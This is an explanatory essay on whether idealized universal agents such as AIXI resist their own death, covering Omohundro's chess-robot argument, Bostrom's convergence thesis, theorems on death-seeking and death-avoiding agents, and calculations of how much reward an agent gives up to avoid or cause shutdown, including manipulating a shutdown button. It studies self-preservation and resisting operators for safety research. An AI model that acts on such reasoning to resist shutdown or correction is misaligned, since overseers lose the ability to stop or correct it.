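# What universal-agent results show about instrumental self-preservation

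## The claim that agents resist death, and the agents used to test it

Instrumental self-preservation is the tendency of a goal-directed system to avoid its own destruction because it needs to exist to reach its goal. A system can have this tendency without fearing death or valuing its life, as long as it works out that it will achieve less once it is gone. Since the late 2000s, writers on artificial intelligence have cited this tendency as a reason advanced systems might be hard to switch off. Whether the argument for it is correct depends on how the system values being dead, what it expects from its future, and how far ahead it looks, which the usual one- or two-sentence versions don't specify.

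One way to check this claim is to study universal agents, a concept from theoretical computer science. These are idealized decision-makers that can learn any environment a computer program could simulate and that plan for the highest expected reward. The best known is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. No computer can run AIXI, but its definition is exact enough for mathematicians to prove what it would do when one of its options leads to death. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved several such results, and they cite the informal argument about self-preservation when interpreting them.

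### Omohundro's chess robot

That argument comes from the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will show a number of "drives", tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Systems that pursue goals, in his account, will have drives to model their own operation and to improve themselves. Self-improvement then leads them to represent their goals as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. Omohundro explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, that even a neural network or a theorem prover would end up with a utility function, because systems without one waste resources. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, and a shrewd trader can take money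 from it on the way. A system that can rewrite its own code has a reason to remove such weaknesses before anyone exploits them, and the limit of that process is an agent that maximizes expected utility.

Suppose such an agent is a robot whose goal is to play chess. Omohundro observed that if someone turns the robot off or destroys it, it plays no more games. An action that lets this happen has very low utility by the robot's own values, so the robot will "act strongly to try and prevent that". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reduced the argument to a single conditional and remarked that his nine-year-old nephew understood it easily.

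The argument is that short only because much of what it needs stays in the background. Spelled out, the premises are these:

- A system earns no utility once someone has switched it off.
- The future that the system would otherwise have holds positive value, by the system's own measure.
- That value will not come about unless the system itself survives.

Whether a rational agent resists being switched off depends largely on how its goal is scored. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a fuller statement of the argument, Omohundro gives the robot a utility function that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The number of wins cannot fall below zero, so no future is worse for this robot than being switched off. But if each defeat subtracts a point, a robot that expects to lose more games than it wins also expects a negative score from playing on, and being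 switched off, worth zero, becomes its best option. In the 2016 wording, the goal is to play good chess. If that means a high average quality of play, a robot that expects its coming games to fall below its average so far does better to stop. Both of these robots are as rational as Omohundro's. Universal agents are just as sensitive to scoring, since moving all rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 can turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it.

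Omohundro weakens the assumption that a system must itself survive to promote its goal. A system can copy itself, or build proxy agents that promote the same utility function, and scatter them so that losing any one matters less. He still expects each copy to keep protecting itself, because it will be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others', but that reason seems weak for exact digital copies.

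### Bostrom's version, and the exceptions

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) put the idea in more general and more guarded terms and called it the instrumental convergence thesis. Certain things would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. A final goal is one that the agent pursues for its own sake. If that goal extends some way into the future, then in many scenarios the agent can make success more likely by acting later, which gives it a reason now to survive.

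Each step of the argument is qualified. An agent has no such reason to survive if its goal ends today or if its later presence would change nothing. Bostrom concludes only that agents would care about their survival "to some degree", under "a fairly wide range of conditions".

Bostrom doubts that a modest goal would remove an agent's reason to acquire resources. An agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could make them, use extra resources to verify the count, and then verify it again, for as long as no other action had higher expected utility. By the same argument, it would have some reason to stay alive. But that reason weakens with every check, and a small disadvantage of staying alive would soon outweigh it.

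Bostrom also doubts part of Omohundro's argument that agents will become perfectly rational maximizers. A clever bookmaker can exploit an agent with incoherent beliefs, but an agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, loses little by being incoherent and may save effort. This dispute doesn't affect universal agents, because they maximize expected reward by definition. Results about them can therefore test whether maximizing leads to self-preservation, but not whether real systems will become maximizers.

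Humans often seem to value survival for itself. Bostrom stresses that an artificial agent need not have any such intrinsic goal, and for much the same reason he finds the word "drive" misleading. Filing a tax return helps people pursue many of their other aims, but nobody says they have a drive to do it. An agent that values survival for itself can behave differently from one that values it only as a means. Suppose the chess robot's utility counts every win on its machine, whichever program is playing, and an engineer proposes to delete the robot and install a stronger program that will win twice as many games. A robot with only instrumental reasons to survive would accept, but one that also values survival for itself would refuse if it valued survival enough.

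Omohundro and Bostrom both list exceptions to the claim that agents have reason to keep their goals unchanged, which is separate from the claim that they have reason to stay alive. Omohundro names three cases: a utility function that refers to its own stored value, a utility function so large that parts of it are not worth storing, and an agent that adds a desire for retribution to its goals, and lets others see it, to deter attack. Bostrom lists four, with some overlap. An agent might change its goals to win the trust of partners, to satisfy or frustrate other people's preferences about those goals, to satisfy its own preferences about them, or to save storage.

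Omohundro and Bostrom both qualify the claim that agents will try to survive. Omohundro's definition of a drive allows for designers to counteract it. Bostrom adds that software agents can switch bodies and make exact duplicates, so preserving one particular physical implementation "need not be an important instrumental value" for them. He regards keeping the same final goals as in a sense more fundamental than survival. The philosopher Gallow later tested the convergence thesis with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*. He found that even agents with randomly chosen desires are biased toward preserving those desires and toward choices that leave less to chance.

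### Avoiding death, paying to avoid it, and fighting for it

Omohundro moves quickly from "the robot does badly if it is off" to "the robot will stop you". That step involves three claims that need different amounts of support.

The weakest version of the claim is that an agent avoids certain death. This requires only that the agent value an option that surely kills it less than one that does not, by any margin. For example, a robot that values wins and expects just one more will prefer that win to death, which brings it none.

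Whether an agent will make a sacrifice to reduce its risk of death depends on the size of the risk, how much the agent expects to gain if it survives, and how much it must give up. Suppose a robot expects to win its next 1,000 games, and making a backup that removes all risk of death would mean giving up ten of those wins. The backup leaves it with 990 certain wins, so it is worth making only if the risk of dying before the first game exceeds 1 per cent. If the robot cares only about its next 20 games, the same backup takes away half its expected wins, and the risk must exceed 50 per cent. Omohundro's predictions that systems will harden themselves physically, store their data redundantly and disperse it over several locations depend on the same quantities.

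The claim that an agent will resist people requires further assumptions. In Omohundro's 2013 version, the robot first adopts the subgoal of not being unplugged. If it believes that the roboticist will persist, it adopts the further subgoal of stopping him permanently, and because its utility function gives no negative weight to murder, it becomes a killer. This follows only if the robot has an accurate enough model of the roboticist, a means of stopping him that is likely to work, and no easier way to avoid being unplugged.

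In the same essay, Omohundro describes easier alternatives to resistance. He argues that a system will accept a change to its goals if the alternative is worse for its current goals, as shutdown usually is. A defeated military system would rather keep some of its original goals than be destroyed, and a criminal system may agree to "rehabilitation" to stay out of prison. By that logic, a chess robot threatened with unplugging might agree to play checkers as well. This would compromise its original goal, but it would avoid death without resisting anyone.

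Bostrom expects agents in many situations to have reason to eliminate threats to themselves, but he also warns that convergent reasons let us predict an agent's intermediate aims, not the particular actions it will take. So a proof that some agent avoids death does not by itself prove that it would fight its operators.

### Percepts, policies and value

AIXI and related agents belong to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that act to obtain reward. At each step t, the agent takes an action a_t, and the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation o_t and a numerical reward r_t. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the history. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every history, and formally the agent is its policy. An environment assigns probabilities to the next percept, given the history and the latest action. These probabilities can depend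 on the entire history but not on future actions.

Later rewards usually count for less. Each step k has a discount weight γ_k, and in the most common scheme this weight shrinks by a constant factor γ at each step. The next ten steps carry about 65 per cent of the remaining weight when γ = 0.9, but less than 10 per cent when γ = 0.99. The discount factor therefore sets the agent's horizon, and so how much of the future it stands to lose by dying.

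The value of a policy is the discounted reward that it can expect from now on, divided by the total weight that remains:

V = (1/Γ_t) × [γ_t × E(r_t) + γ_{t+1} × E(r_{t+1}) + γ_{t+2} × E(r_{t+2}) + …]

Γ_t = γ_t + γ_{t+1} + γ_{t+2} + …

E(r_k) is the expected reward at step k, which is the sum of each possible reward multiplied by its probability. Dividing by Γ_t makes the value a weighted average, so an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of exactly 1 at every step. The standard definition of Γ_t is the sum of the weights from step t onward. Martin and colleagues print it as the sum from step 1 to step t, which must be a slip. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, their version would give the same constant reward a value of 2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second and 2/7 at the third.

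This definition builds in a premise of the chess-robot argument. All value reaches the agent through its own percepts, and no copy or proxy can collect reward for it, so it must survive to receive any reward. Its interest in survival is still instrumental, because the sum includes no reward for being alive as such.

The loop also puts the agent outside the world it acts on, an arrangement that Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues call decoupled agency in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Nobody can edit the agent's policy, and if an operator shuts the agent down, that can show up only as a change in its percepts. The paper extends AIXI to agents that treat themselves as part of the universe and predict their own actions as well as their percepts.

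### AIμ, AIξ and AIXI

Three agents use this value function but differ in what they know. AIμ knows its true environment, μ, so it has nothing to learn and follows the policy with the highest value in μ. It is the simplest case for proofs because it has no mistaken beliefs, so any odd behaviour must come from the definition of value or from the environment.

AIξ is uncertain about which environment it is in. It assigns a positive prior weight to each environment in a finite or countably infinite list. It predicts using the weighted mixture of these environments, written ξ, and follows the policy with the highest value in that mixture. After each percept it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which scales each environment's weight in proportion to the probability that environment gave the percept. If two environments have equal weights, and one gave the latest percept a probability of 0.8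 while the other gave it 0.2, the ratio of their new weights is four to one.

AIXI is the AIξ with the longest list of environments that the theory allows and a prior, based on Ray Solomonoff's work, that favours simpler environments. It gives each environment ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's therefore starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. K is incomputable, which is one reason nobody can build AIXI. Martin and colleagues warn that the computable agents people build may behave differently.

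### Why AIXI's probabilities fall short of 1

Suppose that one of three percepts comes next: a red, a green or a blue light. An ordinary probability measure gives them numbers that add up to 1, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A semimeasure is a probability assignment whose total may fall short. It might give 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which makes 0.9. The missing 0.1 is the semimeasure loss at that step:

L = 1 − (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.1

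AIXI needs semimeasures because it considers programs without knowing which of them work. Suppose there are many programs, each with a weight, and each is supposed to print a colour as its prediction. To calculate the mixture, one runs them all in parallel and, whenever a program prints a colour, adds its weight to that colour's total. After a while, the total is 0.5 for red and 0.3 for green. Then a slow program prints blue, bringing blue's total to 0.1. Programs with a combined weight of 0.1 still haven't printed anything. Some may only need more time, while others are stuck in an endless loop and will never print.

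No algorithm can tell these apart in every case, which is a form of Alan Turing's halting problem. An algorithm also can't identify in advance the programs that will never stop predicting, so one cannot remove the bad programs before starting. But one can approximate each number from below, using estimates that rise as more programs print and never fall. Mathematicians call such a quantity lower semicomputable, and AIXI's list contains every semimeasure of this kind.

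Solomonoff normalization removes the shortfall by dividing each number by the total, but this can make an estimate fall as more predictions arrive. Just before the blue prediction arrived, red's normalized estimate would have been 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Just after, it would have been 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556. Because the estimate fell, it no longer approximates anything from below. Normalization yields a proper measure, but normalizing AIXI's mixture yields one outside the class that AIXI's construction relies on.

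In pure prediction, the missing probability is a technical nuisance, but Martin and colleagues propose interpreting it, in an agent's model of its environment, as the probability that the agent dies at that step. They reason that a policy takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action, so if no percept arrives, the agent can take no further action and the interaction stops. They also point out that for any sequence of death probabilities, some semimeasure has exactly those losses. This is still an interpretation. The loss in AIXI's mixture comes from programs that stop producing output, and nothing in the mathematics connects a looping program with the physical destruction of a machine.

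Under this reading, death has a value of exactly zero without anyone having to choose that value, because percepts that never arrive add nothing to the sum of rewards. An action that brings certain death has a loss of 1, and one that risks death has a loss between 0 and 1, so one can calculate whether an agent would avoid death and how much reward it would give up for safety. The formalism treats an operator who can switch the agent off as one more regularity in the environment. A theorem therefore bears on resistance to that operator only if someone first writes the operator, the switch and the means of blocking it into the environment. Martin and colleagues connect their results to the shutdown problem, the worry that an intelligent agent will have an incentive to resist termination, but they leave a full analysis of it outside the scope of their paper.

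## Theorems for an agent that knows its environment

AIμ knows the probability that each of its actions will kill it, so it chooses death only if death has the highest value among its options. To prove when that happens, Martin and colleagues first give two exact definitions of death.

### Two definitions of death

One definition uses semimeasure loss. After a history h and an action a, with the sum running over every possible next percept e, the loss is:

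L(h, a) = 1 − Σ μ(e | h, a)

The agent dies at step t if μ returns no percept after its action. The loss L(h, a) is the probability that this happens after history h and action a. For the same history, a robot beside a furnace may face a loss of 0 if it stands still and 1 if it steps in.

This departs from the usual meaning of AIμ. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reserves the name for environments that are proper measures, where percepts never stop coming, and Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), treats μ as a measure by convention. An agent in such an environment could never die in the sense just defined, so Martin and colleagues let μ be a semimeasure. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of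 death. That doubt matters less for AIμ than for AIXI, because whoever sets up the AIμ problem can stipulate that the losses in μ are deaths, while AIXI's losses come from programs that stop producing output.

The other definition treats death as a trap, a state the agent can never leave. The death percept is a fixed observation together with a fixed reward r_d. The agent is in the death state if, whatever it does from then on, it receives this percept at every step with probability 1. It dies at the step when it enters this state.

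The choice of observation makes no difference, because nothing the agent does in response can have any effect. But the choice of reward, r_d, matters a great deal because it sets the agent's death value. Value is a weighted average of rewards, so an agent that receives r_d at every step forever has a value of exactly r_d, whatever the discounting. Anyone who uses this definition therefore has to choose a death value.

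An environment could contain both kinds of death, with one action leading to the death state and another causing the agent to stop receiving percepts altogether. Martin and colleagues argue that this only seems to be a problem, because one can convert missing probability into a death state without changing what the agent does.

### Turning missing probability into a percept

The conversion starts from any environment μ and builds a second environment, μ′, by these rules:

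- μ′ has one extra percept, the death percept, which carries a reward of 0.
- While the agent is alive, every ordinary percept has the same probability in μ′ as in μ.
- The death percept gets the probability that is missing in μ, which is L(h, a).
- Once the death percept has occurred, it recurs at every later step with probability 1.

When the agent is about to see a red, green or blue light with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, μ leaves the remaining 0.1 unassigned, while μ′ assigns it to a fourth percept, darkness. An agent that sees darkness once will see only darkness from then on. The four probabilities add up to 1, so μ′ is a proper measure.

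Theorem 5 states that every policy has the same value in μ′ as in μ. The proof splits the expected reward at each future step k into two parts:

expected reward at k in μ′ = (reward from histories in which the agent is alive at k) + (reward from histories in which it is dead at k)

If the agent is alive at step k, it can't have received the death percept earlier, since that percept would have kept repeating. Every percept up to k is therefore ordinary, and ordinary percepts have the same probabilities in both environments. So the part for living histories equals the expected reward at k in μ. The part for dead histories is 0, because every probability in it is multiplied by 0. The expected rewards in μ and μ′ are therefore equal at every step, and so are the discounted totals.

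Suppose the red light gives a reward of 1, the green light 0.5 and the blue light 0. The expected reward at this step in μ is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.65. In μ′, darkness adds 0.1 × 0, so the expected reward is still 0.65. If darkness gave a reward of −1, it would be 0.55, and each later step would bring a further penalty.

Because the theorem holds for every policy, policies rank the same in μ and μ′, so an agent that maximizes value will behave identically in both. Its policy must specify what to do after darkness, but any choice works.

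Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can reason correctly about death without explicitly representing it, so an engineer who searched its model for such a representation might find nothing.

They also take the agreement between the two definitions as a sign that both capture something general about death. If the definitions had led to different behaviour, they remark, one might worry that the results reflected the choice of model. That inference seems too strong, because the definitions agree as a result of the construction of μ′, which sets the death reward to 0. With a death reward of −1 or 0.5, the definitions can lead to different behaviour, so by that test some of the results that follow do reflect the choice of model.

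### Certain death has a value of zero

To find the value of a single action, it helps to write the value function so that it separates the next step from everything after it:

V(h, a) = (1/Γ_t) × Σ μ(e | h, a) × [γ_t × r + Γ_{t+1} × V(h, a, e)]

The sum runs over all possible next percepts e, and r is the reward that comes with e. The bracket adds this reward to the value of continuing from the new history, each weighted by its share of the discount.

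Lemma 6 applies this to an action with a loss of 1. The probabilities of all the next percepts then add up to 0, and since probabilities can't be negative, each one must be 0. Every bracket in the sum is therefore multiplied by 0, so the value of the action is 0.

This proof holds for rewards of any size and sign, as long as they are bounded. Certain immediate death has a value of 0 whether the environment gives a reward of 1 million or −1 million per step. The proof also holds for any policy, because the agent never acts again.

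The choice of value function affects how death compares with the alternatives. Hutter's 2005 book used an older definition, which adds up the rewards in histories of length m and then lets m grow without limit. An agent that dies before step m has no history of length m, so even the rewards it collected before dying are left out. Leike and Hutter describe this as conditioning on surviving forever. Suppose every policy carries a 1 per cent risk of death at each step. The chance of surviving m steps is 0.99^m, which shrinks towards 0, so under the older definition every policy has a value of 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that agents using this definition do not maximize expected reward when the environment is a semimeasure but not a measure. Martin and colleagues use the newer definition, under which an agent gets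 credit for everything it earned before it died.

### One choice under two reward ranges

Their example is an environment in which one action (call it "stop") leads to certain death and another ("continue") brings a percept. To illustrate with numbers, suppose that continuing gives a reward of 0.3, that the agent faces the same choice at every later step, and that γ = 0.9. The current step then has one tenth of the remaining discount weight, and later steps have the rest.

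value of stopping = 0

value of continuing = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.3

AIμ continues, and it will do the same at every later step. Now subtract 1 from every reward, so that continuing pays −0.7.

value of stopping = 0

value of continuing = 0.1 × (−0.7) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.07

The future is now worth 0 because the best thing an agent can do after continuing once is stop at the next step. Continuing forever would be worth −0.7. Even one more step would leave AIμ worse off, so it stops at once.

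Theorem 7 generalizes the case with positive rewards. If rewards are bounded and never negative, AIμ will not take an action that leads to certain immediate death. The proof assumes that at least one available action has a nonzero value, which must be positive because no reward is negative. By Lemma 6, the fatal action has a value of 0, so AIμ does not choose it.

Theorem 8 generalizes the case with negative rewards. If rewards are bounded and always negative, and at least one action leads to certain immediate death, AIμ will take such an action. Such an action again has a value of 0. Every other action has a value below 0, because it has some chance of bringing a percept, every percept brings a negative reward, and no later reward can make up for it.

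Martin and colleagues introduce these theorems by saying that non-positive rewards are enough for AIμ to seek death, and they describe the shifted range as running from −1 to 0. But the theorem requires strictly negative rewards. If continuing gives a reward of exactly 0 forever, it has the same value as stopping. Leike and Hutter note that an optimal agent may break ties in any way, so in that case an arbitrary rule would decide whether the agent lived.

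### Why subtracting a constant changes the choice

In ordinary reinforcement learning, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change what an agent should do. Leike and Hutter rely on this when they assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. They point out that if the environment is a measure, replacing every reward r with cr + d doesn't change which policies are best. They allow c to be any real number, but it has to be positive, because a negative c would turn the best policy into the worst.

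It works because in a measure a reward arrives at every step under every policy. Adding d to each reward therefore adds exactly d to the value of every policy, and the gaps between policies stay the same. In a semimeasure, only a living agent collects the extra d. How much a policy gains depends on its discounted lifetime, which is the expected sum of the discount weights over the steps at which the agent is alive:

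new value = c × old value + d × (discounted lifetime / Γ_t)

The fraction is 1 for an agent that continues forever, because its discounted lifetime equals the whole remaining weight Γ_t, and 0 for an agent that stops now. With d = −1, continuing forever therefore loses 1 and stopping now loses nothing. A positive offset rewards staying alive and a negative one penalizes it, so a sufficiently negative offset makes stopping now better than continuing for any length of time.

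The multiplier c has no such effect, because multiplying a death value of 0 by c leaves it at 0. Doubling or halving all the rewards would therefore leave AIμ's choices unchanged. The abstract reports that behaviour can change radically under "positive linear transformations of the reward signal", but only the added constant causes this change.

The problem is easy to see if we treat death as an explicit state, a percept with its own reward, because we can then subtract 1 from that reward along with all the others.

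| Case | Continue forever | Stop now | AIμ's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0.3 | 0 | Continue |
| Rewards lowered by 1, death still worth 0 | −0.7 | 0 | Stop |
| Rewards lowered by 1, death lowered too | −0.7 | −1 | Continue |

When the value of death falls with the other rewards, continuing is still better by 0.3. When it stays at 0, the agent faces a different problem, because living has become worse relative to dying. The reversal is therefore consistent with the usual rule about adding constants. Lowering the rewards in a semimeasure does not add the constant everywhere, because there is no death reward to add it to.

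Work on AIXI standardly takes rewards to lie between 0 and 1. In a proper measure, that is only a choice of units. In a semimeasure, however, it makes death the worst possible outcome, while a range from −1 to 0 makes death the best. Martin and colleagues conclude that the reward range in a sense sets the strength of a universal agent's drive to preserve itself, and they use this idea to sketch a safety mechanism.

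### Delayed death, empty lives and mixed rewards

Both theorems apply only to death that is certain and immediate. They don't cover an action with a 99 per cent chance of killing the agent, where the choice depends on the value of the 1 per cent chance of survival. They also don't rule out AIμ choosing an action that will certainly kill it a little later.

Suppose the agent can grab a reward of 1 now, after which anything it does at the next step will kill it. Alternatively, it can collect 0.4 at every step forever. All the rewards are non-negative, as Theorem 7 requires. With γ = 0.5, the current step carries half of the remaining weight:

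value of grabbing = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

value of the steady income = 0.4

AIμ grabs the reward and dies one step later. This doesn't contradict Theorem 7, because grabbing is not itself fatal and, once the agent has grabbed, it cannot survive the next step. With γ = 0.9, grabbing is worth only 0.1, so the agent takes the steady reward instead. Whether the agent gives up indefinite survival for one step of high reward depends on its horizon.

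This makes the abstract's description of an agent at one end of the range, "dogmatically self-preserving", too strong for what Theorem 7 establishes. The phrase does fit in a narrower sense. No promised reward can persuade AIμ to take an immediately fatal action if any alternative has positive value, however small, because the reward would have to come with a percept, and AIμ receives no percepts after death. But AIμ can receive a reward one step before death, and a large enough reward will persuade it if its horizon is short enough, whereas a dogmatic agent would still refuse.

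The assumption that some action has a nonzero value also excludes cases where an agent with non-negative rewards can expect only zeros for the rest of its life. Living forever and dying at once then have the same value, so the agent is indifferent between them. Martin and colleagues set such cases aside because they involve no interesting decision. But an agent with an intrinsic survival goal would choose the life of zeros, so AIμ's indifference confirms that its interest in survival is entirely instrumental.

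Neither theorem covers rewards that are sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Lemma 6 still determines what AIμ does. It avoids certain immediate death if some other action has a positive value, and it chooses death if every other action has a negative one. The signs of individual rewards no longer settle the matter, because a bad stretch may lead to a good one. Imagine that staying alive pays −0.2 for the next five steps and 0.5 at every step after that:

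value of staying alive = −0.2 × (1 − γ^5) + 0.5 × γ^5

With γ = 0.9, this comes to about 0.21, so AIμ endures the five bad steps. With γ = 0.7, it comes to about −0.08, so AIμ prefers to die now. The switch happens at about γ = 0.78. Both agents face the same environment and rewards and know exactly what will happen, but the one with the shorter horizon gives too little weight to the good steps that follow to wait for them.

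Theorem 8 predicts what AIμ does only when a fatal action is available. The value function also shows what it does when there is none. An agent that earns −0.7 at every step would accept −1 for one step if that gave it access to a fatal action at the next. With γ = 0.9, this route has a value of −0.1, against −0.7 for living on. Such an agent may therefore work to reach its death, and an operator who wanted to keep it running could find it as uncooperative as Omohundro's robot.

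### Omohundro's premises in the theorems

Theorem 7 reproduces the argument about the chess robot with all three of its premises in place, though they enter in different ways.

Lemma 6 establishes the premise that the agent receives no reward once it is dead. Omohundro has to derive this premise from the content of the goal, since a chess-playing robot can't play chess when it is switched off. For AIμ, it follows from the value function, whatever the rewards are for. The premise that the agent itself must survive also follows from the value function, because rewards reach the agent only through its own percepts. Theorem 7 has to assume the remaining premise, that the future has positive value, by requiring that no reward is negative and that some action has a nonzero value.

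Theorem 8 removes only that last premise. A dead agent still earns nothing, but everything a living agent could earn is now negative, so the same reasoning leads the agent to choose death. Omohundro gave being turned off a "very low" utility for the chess robot, but under negative rewards it has the highest utility the agent can get. Even under Theorem 7, nobody has proved that the utility of death is "very low". Death is worse than the best alternative by exactly the value of that alternative, which was 0.3 in the example and could be 0.001.

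A defender of Omohundro could correctly reply that his agents maximize a utility function over outcomes, and that adding a constant to such a function doesn't change any choice. The function gives a number to the outcome in which the robot is off, so the constant is added there too, as in the last row of the table. Shifting every reward except the one for death therefore doesn't work on such a robot. But Omohundro's argument still needs the missing premise, because a utility function can rank being off above everything else the robot can expect, and maximizing expected utility doesn't rule that out.

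A designer can choose negative rewards without thinking about shutdown, so they need not be deliberate countermeasures of the kind Omohundro (2008) allowed for when he claimed that a chess robot will resist being turned off "without special precautions". For example, someone who builds a delivery robot could encourage punctuality by giving it a point for every minute it is on schedule, or by deducting a point for every minute it is late. If the robot is a universal agent with a semimeasure for its model, and it expects to be late now and then, the first scheme gives it a reason to stay switched on, while the second gives it a reason to switch itself off.

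## Calculations of how much risk of death an agent accepts

Theorems 7 and 8 cover actions that kill the agent for certain, but most dangerous actions only risk death. A delivery robot that cuts across a busy road will probably reach the other side. Whether the short cut makes sense depends on how much time it saves, how likely a collision is, and how much the robot would lose in one. For an agent like AIμ, which knows the risks it runs, we can calculate from the definition of value how much risk it accepts for a given gain. The resulting thresholds are not published theorems.

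### A price on time alive

When death is worth 0, adding a constant c, the reward offset, to every reward changes each policy's value in proportion to its discounted lifetime. With discount weights that sum to 1:

new value = old value + c × (discounted lifetime)

The offset acts as a price on time alive. A positive c is a wage for every step the agent survives, and a negative c is a rent. If policy A has value V_A and discounted lifetime D_A, and policy B has V_B and D_B, the agent is indifferent between them when the offset is:

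c = −(V_A − V_B) / (D_A − D_B)

The agent prefers A on one side of this point and B on the other. The formula has no solution when the two lifetimes are equal and the values differ, because the offset then adds the same amount to both policies. So the usual rule that adding a constant doesn't change preferences holds for every offset only if all policies have the same discounted lifetime.

That condition can hold in a world where the agent is sure to die. If every step carries a 1 per cent risk of death whatever the agent does, and γ = 0.9, every policy has a discounted lifetime of about 0.91. The agent will probably die within a hundred steps, but no offset will change its behaviour, because nothing it does affects how long it lives.

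### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter give a small example in which lifetimes do differ, which they call the "perilous" environment. One action pays 1 and is safe. The other pays 2 but ends the interaction with probability 1/2. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. To collect its reward at step t, an agent that always takes the risky action must survive t gambles in a row, which has probability (1/2)^t:

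value of always playing safe = 1 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1

value of always taking the risk = 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

The sums in brackets are the discounted lifetimes, 1 for the safe policy and 1/3 for the risky one. Adding c to every reward therefore changes the policies' values to 1 + c and 2/3 + c/3. Lowering the rewards reduces the safe policy's value three times as much as the risky policy's, so the agent prefers the risky policy when c is below −1/2.

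| Offset | Safe reward | Risky reward | Value of playing safe | Value of taking the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | 3 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

Switching between the two actions brings no advantage, because a surviving agent faces the same choice at every step.

With an offset of −0.6, all the rewards are still positive, so Theorem 7 applies and the agent would refuse an action that was certain to kill it. Yet it accepts a 50% risk of death at every step, preferring this to living forever with a reward of 0.4 per step. Its chance of surviving ten steps is 1 in 1,024, and on average it receives one percept before it dies. Theorem 7 therefore does not extend to the risk of death, and an agent whose rewards are all positive may still take large risks with its survival.

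The order of the reward and the risk of death also matters. In Wyeth and Hutter's arithmetic, the agent receives the 2 only if it survives the gamble. If the reward came just before the gamble instead, the agent would be twice as likely to collect each reward. The risky policy would then be worth 4/3, and the agent would choose it without any offset. Knowing only that an action gives a reward of 2 and a 50% chance of death is therefore not enough to predict whether the agent will take it.

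### How the horizon changes the choice

With rewards of 1 and 2 and no offset, even the most short-sighted agent has no reason to gamble. The risky action pays 1 on average, the same as the safe one, and it also puts the future at stake. If the risky action pays 3, the choice depends on the horizon. With weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on:

value of always playing safe = γ / (1 − γ)

value of always taking the risk = 3γ / (2 − γ)

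The second is larger when γ is below 1/2, so the agent takes the risk only when it gives the next step less than half the weight of this one.

A fixed number of remaining steps has a similar effect. Suppose an agent has m steps left, doesn't discount, and earns 1 at each step. It can take a single gamble, in which it dies with probability 1/2 and otherwise gets 4 for this step and then continues as usual.

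value of declining = m

value of accepting = 1/2 × (4 + m − 1) = (m + 3) / 2

Accepting the gamble is better than declining it only if the number of steps left, m, is below 3. With two steps left, accepting is worth 2.5 and declining is worth 2. With ten left, accepting is worth 6.5 and declining is worth 10.

One rule covers all these cases. Let H be the remaining weight, measured in units of the current step's weight. It equals 1/(1 − γ) under constant discounting and m when there are m undiscounted steps. Playing safe earns s per step before the offset. The risky action kills the agent with probability p and, if it survives, brings an extra reward x on top of everything it would have earned anyway. The agent takes the risk if:

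(1 − p) × [x + H × (s + c)] > H × (s + c)

which rearranges to:

x > [p / (1 − p)] × H × (s + c)

The extra reward must exceed the odds of death multiplied by the value of the rest of the agent's life. In the perilous environment, x = 1, p = 1/2, H = 2 and s = 1, so the rule gives c < −1/2 again.

The risk an agent accepts depends on the horizon and the reward per step only through their product, so multiplying the horizon by ten has the same effect as multiplying the reward per step by ten. The next table shows the largest risk of death that an agent will accept for one extra point of reward, if it receives 1 per step before the offset.

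| Discount factor | Offset −0.9 (earns 0.1) | No offset (earns 1) | Offset +9 (earns 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | 33% | 4.8% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.99 | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

If an agent accepts a risk of death of up to 9 per cent for one point, an observer can't tell from this whether it has a short horizon and ordinary rewards or a long horizon and low rewards.

The same reasoning shows how much reward an agent would give up to stay switched on. If its operators are about to switch it off with probability p, preventing this is worth p × H × (s + c) to the agent. For a risk of 10 per cent and a reward of 1 per step, that is 1 point when γ = 0.9 and 10 points when γ = 0.99. *The Shutdown Problem*, a paper on designing agents that leave their shutdown button alone, proves a related result for agents that satisfy a few innocuous-seeming conditions. The more patient such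 an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to manipulate the button, which includes causing someone to press it. The calculation above has the same implication. If s + c is negative, the agent will give up reward to be switched off, and a more patient agent will give up more.

### BoMAI and the sealed room

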